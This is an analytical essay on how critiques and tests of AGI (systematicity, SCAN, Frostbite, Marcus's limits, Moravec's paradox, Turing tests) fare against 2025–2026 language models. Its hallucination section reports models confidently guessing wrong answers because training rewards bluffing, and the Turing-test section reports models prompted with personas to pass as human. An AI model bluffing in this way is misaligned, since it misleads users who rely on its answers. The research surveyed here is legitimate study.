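Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), found a different weakness in the neural networks of their day. Their argument has five steps:

1. Human thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
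2. This is not a coincidence, so a theory of how the mind is built should explain it.
3. A "classical" theory does explain it. If thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and the mind's operations respond to how the parts fit together, then a mind that can build one of these thoughts has everything it needs to build the other.
4. A connectionist network has no such parts. A link between two units means only that one affects the other, and training sets the strength of the links from the statistics of past experience. A network could therefore have one of the thoughts without the other.
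5. An engineer could make a network carry out the operations of a classical system, but then the classical theory would explain the systematicity and the network would only be the hardware.

*Systematicity redux* describes a dilemma for connectionism: it either can't explain systematic thought or explains it by becoming a version of the theory it was supposed to replace.

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrated the fourth step with a network that represents a belief as a set of active features. For "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", the features might be John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient. But "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally" activates the same six features. A designer could add one feature for being the one who loves Mary and another for being the one who hates Sally, but would eventually need about as many features as the language has sentences.

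Some critics rejected the first step and argued that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed. Others built better networks. Paul Smolensky's tensor networks represent each word and each role as a list of numbers and multiply them together. Suppose John is (1, 0) and Mary is (0, 1), while the agent's role is (1, 0) and the patient's is (0, 1). Multiplying each word by its role and adding the results gives a two-by-two grid:

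| Thought | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Mary loves John | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The two grids differ even though they are built from the same parts, and any name can take either role. *Systematicity* reports that two widely used kinds of network generalised less than human subjects did, and that tensor networks overcame this limitation. A follower of Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that Smolensky had built in the classical structure. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several such models and concludes that it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

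The second half of the dilemma matters much less for AGI than for psychology, because an engineer who wants a machine to reason well doesn't need to care whether its network counts as classical. The engineer needs to know whether ordinary networks learn to recombine familiar parts through ordinary training, and researchers can test that directly.

### "Jump" and "jump twice"

Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017) introduced such a test, called SCAN. It contains 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and a neural network must translate each command into a sequence of actions. "Jump left" becomes a left turn and a jump, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs of recurrent network, which read a command one word at a time, and split the commands between training and testing in several ways.

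| What was new in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on that command alone | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on that command alone | 1.2% |

In the last test, the network had learned "jump", "run" and "run twice" but couldn't carry out "jump twice". It did much better with "turn left", because turning left is also part of other commands, such as "walk left". Training had therefore shown the network how that action combines with others. Even then, one network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed at the shorter "jump right and turn left".

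Lake and Baroni tested whether a few examples would help the networks generalise. When they added 8 combined commands with "jump" to the training, accuracy on the remaining combinations was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. The networks could evidently generalise, but they improved gradually as examples were added, whereas a person who had grasped the rule would apply it to any verb. A network for translating English into French had similar trouble. After training on "I am daxy" 1,000 times, it correctly translated only one of eight other sentences containing the invented word.

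Other researchers disputed what SCAN measured. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that success at it doesn't necessarily require strong generalisation. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports much better results from a recurrent network with a different design. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks, which process several neighbouring words together, also did better. However, their errors were unsystematic, which suggested they had not fully mastered any of the rules. These results weakened the case against neural networks in general, but not the original finding about standard recurrent networks.

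### Nine hundred hours of Frostbite

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2017) contrasted two accounts of learning. In one, a learner finds patterns that predict the right answer. In the other, it builds a causal model of the world, which it can use to explain what happened, imagine what might have happened instead and plan what to do. Lake and colleagues argued that people mainly build models, starting from an infant's basic understanding of objects and other people's goals, and that most neural networks of the time only recognised patterns.

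Their main example was *Frostbite*, a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) had learned to play 49 Atari games from the pixels and the score, and matched or beat a professional gamer at 29 of them. It did not match the gamer at *Frostbite*, which requires planning several steps ahead.

| Player | Practice | Score compared with the professional's |
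|---|---|---|
| Professional gamer | About 2 hours | 100% |
| Original DQN | About 924 hours | Under 10% |
| Improved DQN | 2 hours | Under 3.5% |
| Improved DQN | 116 hours | 19% |
| Improved DQN | 231 hours | 46% |
| Improved DQN | Full training | 83% |

Random play scores about 1.5%, so the improved network had learned almost nothing in its first two hours. Another version eventually reached 96%. Two of the paper's authors tried the game after watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. One scored 7,810 points after 15 minutes of practice, compared with the professional's average of 4,335.

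The network also couldn't change its goal without retraining. A person who has learned *Frostbite* can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by only a little to avoid embarrassing them. Lake and colleagues thought people can do this because they learn how the game works, not just which action scores well in each situation.

One reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, because the human brings years of experience to the game and the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, since people never start from scratch and a machine meant to learn like them needs rich prior knowledge too. They left open how it would get that knowledge, though they thought future networks might learn some of it. They didn't propose training on huge amounts of text, which is one answer. It gives a language model so much background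 that it can understand a new goal from one sentence, which the DQN couldn't do. But it also makes the data problem harder to judge, because a model that may need only one example of a new task has already read more text than a person could read in thousands of years.

### Marcus's theory of why networks fail

In *Deep Learning* (January 2018), Marcus listed ten concerns about the technique. He traced many of them to networks' difficulty with cases unlike their training examples, which he had shown in experiments in 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers, with one input and one output for each digit, using only even numbers as examples. The networks correctly copied some even numbers they had not seen, but failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, they produced 14.

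In binary, 15 is 1111 and 14 is 1110. The last digit of an even number is always 0, so the last output had learned only to stay off when the network was trained on even numbers. Learning to copy the other digits didn't help, because each output had its own connections. A person would see a single rule, "copy whatever is there". Marcus concluded that such networks can generalize between their training examples but not beyond the region those examples cover, which he called the training space.

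Marcus argued that this weakness had persisted in much larger networks. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had tested 16 systems that answered questions about a paragraph. When they inserted an irrelevant but similar-looking sentence, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. A program that had mastered the Atari game *Breakout* failed when researchers moved its paddle to a different height. Marcus wanted to combine deep learning with other methods, not abandon it, because he thought it couldn't reach AGI alone.

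### When a critic is right about the cause and wrong about the result

These predictions are hard to judge because the systems changed in several ways at once. Developers built much larger networks, trained them on far more text, rewarded them for correct reasoning and connected them to search engines and other software. If a current system succeeds where a 2018 network failed, the critic may have been wrong about neural networks, or the additions may have supplied what he said was missing.

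The size of the training data also makes it hard to tell which cases are new to a model. Marcus knew that odd numbers lay outside his networks' training space because he had chosen the examples. When a model trained on much of the internet succeeds, it may have reasoned about a new case, or the case may not have been new. When it fails, people can blame novelty afterwards. R&D World quotes Marcus as saying in October 2025 that systems "can often have problems" outside the kinds of things they were trained on, and that he had written about this in 1998. His claim is probably true, but it is too vague to predict which problems a model will fail.

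Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, returned to SCAN with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. They added no symbolic machinery and changed only the training. In their main experiment, the network worked through 100,000 small puzzles, each with its own invented language. In one language, "dax" means a red circle and "dax fep" means three red circles, and the network has to work out what "fep" does to other words. The words change meaning in the next puzzle, so memorising them doesn't help. On a test of this kind, people gave the systematic answer 80.7% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the best version of the network.

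For SCAN, Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of words during training. The transformer's error rate on the "jump" combinations fell from 99.27% with ordinary training to 0.22% with the new method. But it still failed every time on commands that needed longer sequences of actions.

Both sides can claim support from this result. As the critics had said, ordinary training failed to produce systematic behaviour, even in a newer type of network. But Lake and Baroni showed that a standard network could learn it with their method, so the failure was not inherent to neural networks. They acknowledged that the method doesn't automatically handle kinds of generalisation that the network hasn't practised. Marcus could reply that they had widened the range of cases covered by training, but that the network was still limited to that range.

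In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) gave 14 examples to a version of GPT-3, showing how to split a command into simpler ones and solve them in order. The model then got at least 99% of SCAN right, including the longer commands. The researchers supplied the method of splitting, so this doesn't show that the model would have found it alone. But it does show that the 2017 scores weren't evidence that systems based on neural networks would never manage such tasks.

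### Successes and failures in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence against the old criticisms comes from mathematics. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad within the contest's time limit. The organisers write new problems each year and keep them secret until the contest, so the model can't have remembered the solutions. In 2026 Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus acknowledged in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that language models had also correctly solved some open problems in mathematics, though they denied that this amounts to general intelligence. Solving open problems is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the models only fill gaps between known examples, unless those gaps can contain new mathematics.

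*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus and his co-authors cite, also found surprisingly fragile performance when it tested GPT-5 and other leading models on medical benchmarks. The models often answered correctly even after the researchers removed an image that the question depended on, and trivial changes to a prompt could change their answers. A good score on the original questions was therefore weak evidence that a model had used the medical information. Jia and Liang found something very similar in 2017, though on much easier questions.

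In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet progressively larger puzzles, such as the Towers of Hanoi. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero, and supplying the solution method didn't help much. Critics replied that the models had to write out every move. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs, and a person who understood the puzzle perfectly might also make a mistake. A model can avoid the problem by writing a short program that lists the moves. The experiment is therefore better evidence of unreliable execution than of a failure to understand the rule.

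METR's time horizons show how much performance depends on the success rate a user needs. In March 2025, METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about an hour, but an 80% chance only on tasks that take them about 15 minutes. Newer models can do much longer tasks, but a single success is still weak evidence of how often a model will succeed at the same kind of work.

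Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, examined whether good prediction requires a causal model. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' paths accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a law of gravity that made no sense and that differed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network had learned to predict orbits without learning the simple law that produces them. Lake and colleagues had warned of this difference between prediction and explanation. However, a result from one network trained only on orbits can't show how a language model trained on physics textbooks reasons about causes.

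These failures all come from 2025 models, and later models may have overcome some of them. But performance is still uneven. R&D World reported in 2026 that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called current models "very jagged", superhuman at many tasks but still struggling with some very basic ones. Brockman has a commercial reason to play down such weaknesses, which makes his admission more credible.

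### The ten limits today

Marcus said in 2018 that deep learning could not do certain things well. The verdicts below are about whether current language models, together with the software they normally use, can do those things well.

| Marcus's concern | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Needs too much data | Partly overcome | Models can learn a word from its definition, but only after training on trillions of tokens |
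| Is shallow and transfers little | Partly overcome | One model does many kinds of task, but small changes can still upset it |
| Has no natural way to handle hierarchy | Overcome | Models write long programs with many levels of nested structure |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | Partly overcome | Models solve new problems but often judge weak evidence too confidently |
| Is not transparent | Still supported | Researchers can explain only some of a model's outputs |
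| Is poorly integrated with prior knowledge | Partly overcome | Text supplies broad knowledge, but a model may not apply it |
| Can't inherently tell causation from correlation | Partly overcome | Models can explain many causes, but accurate predictions don't guarantee a causal model |
| Presumes a stable world | Still supported | Parameters stay fixed while facts change |
| Can't be fully trusted | Still supported | Altered questions and higher standards of reliability expose failures |
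| Is difficult to engineer with | Still supported | Developers can't guarantee how a model will behave in new conditions |

Hierarchy is the clearest case of a correct observation that led to a wrong forecast. Marcus objected that networks treated a sentence as a flat sequence of words and had to rely on substitutes for its structure, such as word order. He called these substitutes "ultimately inadequate". Language models still receive text as a sequence of tokens, yet they distinguish "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary", one of his examples, and they can write software in which a single misplaced bracket would cause an error. Either the substitutes were adequate or training produced something better inside the network.

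Marcus's complaint that deep learning needs too much data still holds if one counts the text used to train a language model. He defined a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, and pointed out that a person can use the word at once. He wrote that deep learning lacked any mechanism for learning an abstraction from a definition in words. In-context learning now provides one, so that claim is out of date. But a child learns to understand such definitions after hearing a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs.

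Marcus's example about causation was that taller children know more words, although growing doesn't teach them vocabulary. A language model can explain this because people have often written about the effects of age, so its explanation doesn't show that it could discover a cause nobody had described. A model that operates software can at least run an experiment. It can change one line of a program and check whether the fault disappears, which gives it information that text alone doesn't provide.

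Researchers have made some progress on transparency. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers, but their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Marcus was unsure how much transparency would matter in the long run. He thought it would matter less if the systems were robust enough, but they are not yet that robust.

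Marcus's complaint about a stable world is perhaps the most open to dispute. His example was Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu well from people's searches until it missed the peak of the 2013 season. A language model with a search engine can look up this week's flu figures instead of relying on what it learned in training. But a search won't reveal that an old pattern no longer holds if nobody has noticed yet, which was the difficulty in 2013.

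## What did the earlier definitions fail to foresee?

Marcus and Lake described the weaknesses of neural networks that already existed. Most earlier writers had nothing like a language model to study, and they left out some faults that people noticed only after using one. They also expected abilities to arrive in a different order.

### Animals first, language later

Voss planned to start with perception and learning at roughly the level of an animal, with the flexibility of "higher primates or young children", and to leave language, abstract thought and formal logic for later. He argued, partly from evolution, that the differences between humans and the higher animals are small, so he expected modest changes to turn animal-level intelligence into human intelligence. Until then, he thought, work on language was "a costly sideshow". He said the same of robotics, because Helen Keller and Stephen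 Hawking had shown that people can be highly intelligent with severely limited senses or movement.

Language models proved Voss wrong about the order, as they did Brooks, but he was right that developers could make a lot of progress without robots. He could also reply that he had proposed an order for building a machine that keeps learning, something language models still do badly.

The roboticist Hans Moravec came closer when he wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. People now call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991) describes the research behind it. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as college freshmen,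 while the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec argued that this was because animals had been evolving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while humans had been reasoning for perhaps less than 100,000.

Moravec wanted to build robots from the bottom up, as evolution had built animals. He expected robots to follow fixed programs from about 2000, learn from reward and punishment from 2010, and rehearse their actions in a simulated world from 2020. From 2030, engineers would add reasoning, which the rest of the AI industry would have perfected separately. He defined none of these four generations by language. He also grouped common sense with perception as something computers were extremely bad at, but language models learned much of their common sense from text.

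Vision didn't follow Moravec's pattern either. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that deep learning dramatically improved object recognition around 2012 and 2013. Researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared.

In *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (1983), Allen Newell had already rejected the idea behind Moravec's paradox, calling it a "myth" that higher reasoning was easy to automate and recognition hard. He traced this belief to a division among researchers in the 1950s and 1960s. One group wrote programs that manipulated symbols and worked on games and proofs, while the other used continuous quantities and worked on recognising speech and images. Each group chose tasks that suited its methods. Moravec's observation may therefore have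 been partly about the methods of his time, and the success of neural networks at vision supports this reading.

Narayanan objects more generally that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, but researchers ignore those that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and mostly avoid those that are hard for both, such as deciphering lost scripts. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so the paradox seems true. He also denies that reasoning in open-ended fields such as law is easy for AI. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) makes a weaker claim than Moravec's, that a task's difficulty for humans is at best weakly correlated with its difficulty for AI. If that is right, neither how hard a skill is for humans nor how long ago it evolved is a good guide to what machines will learn next.

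### Knowing when not to answer

Five of the seven earlier lists required a system to have some knowledge of its own limits, but none explained what kind of system would lack it. The most practical version was Bieger and Thórisson's 2018 requirement that a system notify a human when it has little confidence in a decision. Voss proposed a related feature, a "system probe" through which his prototype would monitor and control its internal states. He called this "a form of meta-cognition", but its purpose was to adjust settings such as the learning rate, not to check whether a statement was true.

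Engineers who built question-answering systems had gone further. IBM's Watson estimated how likely each possible answer was to be right, and on *Jeopardy!* it pressed the buzzer only when its confidence was high enough. The question about Chicago's airports came in the final round, where every contestant has to answer, so Watson answered "Toronto" and added five question marks to show its low confidence.

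Critics of expert systems had also complained about absurd answers. Moravec wrote that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. Anyone can spot that mistake, but a language model's false statements are often plausible. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

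Kalai and colleagues traced such errors to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate the text it reads. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would be a terrible imitation of human writing. To show that a good imitation must make errors, they compared writing true statements with a simpler task, sorting true statements from false ones. Suppose half the statements in a pile are true and half are plausible errors, and a statement counts as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. Then, apart from small corrections,

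rate of errors when writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors when sorting

If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, the model can only guess it, so almost every birthday it writes for that person will be wrong. Facts that appear only once are nearly as hard to get right. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Mahoney had noticed that a perfect predictor would repeat people's mistakes, but these errors would occur even if every sentence in the training text were true.

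Developers could use the second stage to teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that they often teach it to guess instead, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 20% sure of an answer, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and declining earns none. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and guessing would score better than declining only when the model was more than 50% sure.

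Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in blaming benchmarks, but there is other evidence that training rewards confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones to hedged ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be correct on all inputs, but the proof concerns any departure from the right answer, so it doesn't explain why a model guesses when it could decline. The same paper cites evidence that larger models can judge fairly well how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice questions, so they already have some of the information they need to decline.

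Some models guess far more often than others. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asked 36 models 6,000 difficult factual questions without letting them search for answers, and told them that declining to answer was better than being wrong. In the table, the figures for wrong answers and the Claude 4.1 Opus figure in the last column are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or declined | Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
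|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |

The last column shows what Jackson and colleagues call the hallucination rate. GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, but also made more than twice as many false statements. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found hallucination rates from 22% to 94% in 26 leading models.

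Developers seem to have a lot of control over how often their models guess. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) asked models about facts too obscure for them to know. When GPT-4.1 and its smaller version didn't give the right answer, they gave a wrong one 98–99% of the time rather than refusing. The small versions of GPT-5 did so only 3–4% of the time.

Progress has been slower in software. Programmers reuse published packages of code, and a model that writes a program sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models on about 40,000 requests each and found that they invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they named. The best model tested in 2024 had a rate of 3.59%.

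Extra reasoning may reduce false answers. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested models with questions about what was happening in a command-line terminal. Reasoning models gave false answers 5.9–21.0% of the time and standard models 26.3–56.5%, but the reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens and the standard models only 256. Most models did worst on questions that tested whether they recognised their own uncertainty.

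### Hard tasks without the easy ones

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so an examiner can learn a lot about a person from a few hard questions. Many older tests of machine intelligence relied on the same inference. Anyone who took holding a conversation or earning a university degree as proof of AGI assumed that a machine that could do either could also do easier things.

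Gubrud expected AI to be only roughly like people and to bypass human equivalence. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he also argued that merely reproducing human intelligence in a machine would probably surpass human capability, since the machine would never tire and would have direct access to fast calculation and databases. He was thinking of added strengths, and didn't predict that a machine might write a good legal argument but fail at a task suited to a six-year-old.

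In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". There is one, but in ten trials the model always answered 2 or 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI also got it wrong, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet could by then complete about half of METR's hour-long tasks. Models receive text as tokens rather than individual letters. A model that spells the word out first usually counts correctly, and newer models may do this without being told. The example is therefore better evidence that machine abilities can be uneven than that models will keep miscounting letters.

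Jackson and colleagues found unevenness on a larger scale. Models with high scores on a general index of reasoning, coding and other abilities did not reliably produce more correct facts or fewer false statements. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, did better on their measure of factual accuracy than some newer models that scored higher on most other abilities.

### Tests that the machine may have read

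Developers train language models on much of the public internet, which includes many tests and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) measured its effects using new problems written to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a widely used public collection of school mathematics problems. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, and models more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word tended to show larger drops. The strongest models did about equally well on both sets, so contamination had inflated some scores but did not explain the models' ability in general.

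Hutter's rule on program size, Adams and colleagues' unseen video games and Chollet's secret puzzles were all precautions against developers who prepared for a particular test. A language model can learn the contents of a test from its training data without anyone intending it, and its developer may not know.

Nobody seems to have expected that a system's score might depend on how a prompt was formatted. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues changed the spacing, capital letters and separators in prompts without changing the meaning. The accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. That model is small and old, but Gu and colleagues found in 2025 that trivial changes to a prompt could also alter the answers of leading models. Legg and Hutter's measure happens to avoid the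 problem because it uses rewards instead of instructions, so there is no wording to vary.

### Are these faults in the definitions?

Voss and Moravec made engineering forecasts about the order in which abilities would arrive. That order is not part of what AGI means, so someone can reject the forecasts and still accept Voss's definition.

Some definitions also cover false statements without mentioning them. A machine that plans a battle around a bridge that doesn't exist isn't usable for planning battles, so it fails Gubrud's definition. Legg and Hutter's formula handles false statements less well, because it penalises a false answer only in environments where a wrong answer gets a lower reward than no answer. If an environment treats the two the same, as most benchmarks do, an agent that bluffs will score higher than one that admits ignorance. The formula has this weakness whatever technology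 the agent uses.

Uneven ability causes little trouble for definitions that require a machine to do "every task", since any gap disqualifies it, or for those that say "most", since they permit gaps. Tests that treated one impressive feat as proof of everything else were mistaken, because they assumed that abilities found together in people would also be found together in machines. Tests are also vulnerable to contamination, which no definition could prevent, though Chollet's at least counts prior exposure to the answers against a system.

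The earlier definitions don't account for sensitivity to prompts. Nilsson, Gubrud and the survey writers all defined AGI by what a machine can do, but did not say whose instructions it must be able to follow. If a model does a paralegal's work well when an expert writes the prompt and badly when a partner at the firm writes it, those definitions don't settle whether it can do the job. Any machine that takes instructions in ordinary language could have this problem, so the definitions needed to address it even before language models existed.

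## How do the systems of 2026 fare against the old tests?

The wording of a prompt also affects results on the oldest of these tests. In 2025, GPT-4.5 beat real people at a version of Turing's imitation game when researchers told it what sort of person to imitate, but it usually lost without those instructions. Results on the other old tests are mixed. In the table, "not shown" means the evidence falls short of the criterion or concerns a different task, not that a machine tried and failed.

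| Test | Criterion | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game, 1950 | The interrogator errs as often as with two human players | Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games (2025) | Met in short typed chats |
| Turing's forecast, 1950 | At most 70% correct after five minutes, by about 2000 | The same games, with 27% correct | Met, about 25 years late |
| Lovelace Test, 2001 | The designers can't explain what the machine created | Poems and stories by recent language models | Too vague to judge |
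| Employment test, 2005 | The fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably | Office tasks by GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Fraction unknown, but below 100% |
| Coffee test, 2007 | A robot makes coffee in a stranger's home | Robots that made espresso or tidied unfamiliar kitchens (2025) | Not shown |
| Robot college student | A robot takes classes as humans do and earns a degree | Language models' exam results | Not shown |
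| Winograd schemas, 2012 | At least 90% correct, the mark for the contest's prize | Language models trained on similar questions (2019) | Met |
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Most professions, as well as a typical human | Office tasks by GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Not shown |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Every task, unaided, better and more cheaply | People still do much manual work better | Not met |
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | Highly autonomous, and better than humans at most economically valuable work | Office tasks by GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Too vague to judge |
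| ARC, 2019 | No pass mark for AGI | Near-perfect scores on the first version (2026) | Nearly exhausted |
| Metaculus's "weakly general AI", 2020 | One system meets four conditions | Different systems, each tested on part of the list | Not shown |

The Lovelace Test has become almost too easy to pass. Developers can't fully explain how a language model produced a particular poem, so nearly any poem would qualify, even a bad one.

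### Conversation

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) used an arrangement close to Turing's. An interrogator typed to two hidden witnesses on a split screen for five minutes. The interrogator knew that one was a person and the other a machine, and then had to choose the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research.

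In some games, models received only a statement that they were taking part in a Turing test. In others, they also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With the persona, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. Without it, the figures were 36% and 38%. Interrogators chose the 1960s program ELIZA in 23% of games and GPT-4o in 21%.

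Turing's criterion compares the machine with a man who pretends to be a woman. Jones and Bergen didn't measure how often men succeed at this, but a man could hardly expect to seem more like a woman than a real woman does, so 50% is a demanding standard. GPT-4.5 exceeded it, as interrogators judged it to be the human 73% of the time. A rate that far from chance shows that they noticed a difference between the two witnesses but took it as a sign of humanity.

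A critic might object that the researchers, not the model, worked out how to seem human. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen himself pointed out this weakness. But Turing's rules don't exclude such help, and a persona is one more instruction in the machine's program.

The result held up in longer conversations. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and gave them 15 minutes. Interrogators chose GPT-5 in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

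Researchers in Finland predicted that their judges would do better than chance because Finnish language and culture would be harder for a model to imitate. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that the judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The prediction failed, but 36 games are too few to rule out a modest ability to spot the machine.

Machines do much worse at passing for human when they speak than when they type. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged real speakers human 86.7% of the time in English and 70.0% in Chinese. The best systems reached only 37.8% and 36.6%, and GPT-4o reached 25.9% in English. Turing's game is typed, so these results don't count against his criterion, but they do show how much typing helps the machine.

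According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, people for decades considered passing the Turing test a strong indicator of AGI. Jones and Bergen's games give little support to that view. Turing's sample interrogator asked for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move, but most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings. They tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person. Bergen concluded that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) also lists older objections, including that the test is hard to standardise and is a limited proxy for general intelligence.

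### Pronouns, exams and an Atari game

At a contest based on Winograd schemas in 2016, the best program answered 58% of the questions correctly, far short of the 90% it needed. Three years later, several language models passed 90% after their developers trained them further on similar questions. Vid Kocijan and colleagues described this history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped Levesque write the original challenge.

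Levesque wanted questions that a machine could answer only by thinking about the world, and the extra training undermined this purpose. In *Back to Square One* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave credit only when a model answered both versions of a schema correctly, such as the pair about the trophy and the suitcase. Under this stricter scoring, well-known models without the extra training did no better than chance. The paper concluded that most of the apparent progress came from training on questions like those in the test. Today's models are far more capable and can usually explain their answers, but they have probably read the trophy question many times.

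Winograd schemas are also the second of Metaculus's four conditions for "weakly general AI". The evidence for each condition comes from different systems:

- **Turing test.** GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 did well enough in Jones and Bergen's games to suggest that they could meet this condition. Metaculus, however, refers to the Loebner silver prize, and that contest is no longer held, so someone would have to decide what counts as equivalent.
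- **Winograd schemas.** OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, a large and difficult set of such questions. That is just below the required 90%, and a newer model may well exceed it.
- **SAT mathematics.** OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800, around the 89th percentile, when the condition requires only the 75th. But GPT-4 received most of the questions as text, not as images of the pages, and outsiders can't check whether its training data contained fewer than ten SAT exams.
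- ***Montezuma's Revenge*.** A program called Go-Explore mastered the game several years ago, but it needed billions of frames of play. The permitted 100 hours amount to about 22 million frames.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, learns some unfamiliar games in very few moves, so the last condition may no longer be the hardest. But those games wait for the player to act, while *Montezuma's Revenge* requires well-timed jumps. A language model has probably been trained on guides to the game, which the condition doesn't forbid.

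### Paid work

Working out Nilsson's score would require testing machines in more than 1,500 jobs. Researchers have tested samples of work instead, and the results depend heavily on the sample. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations and had professionals compare the models' work with human experts' work without knowing which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons.

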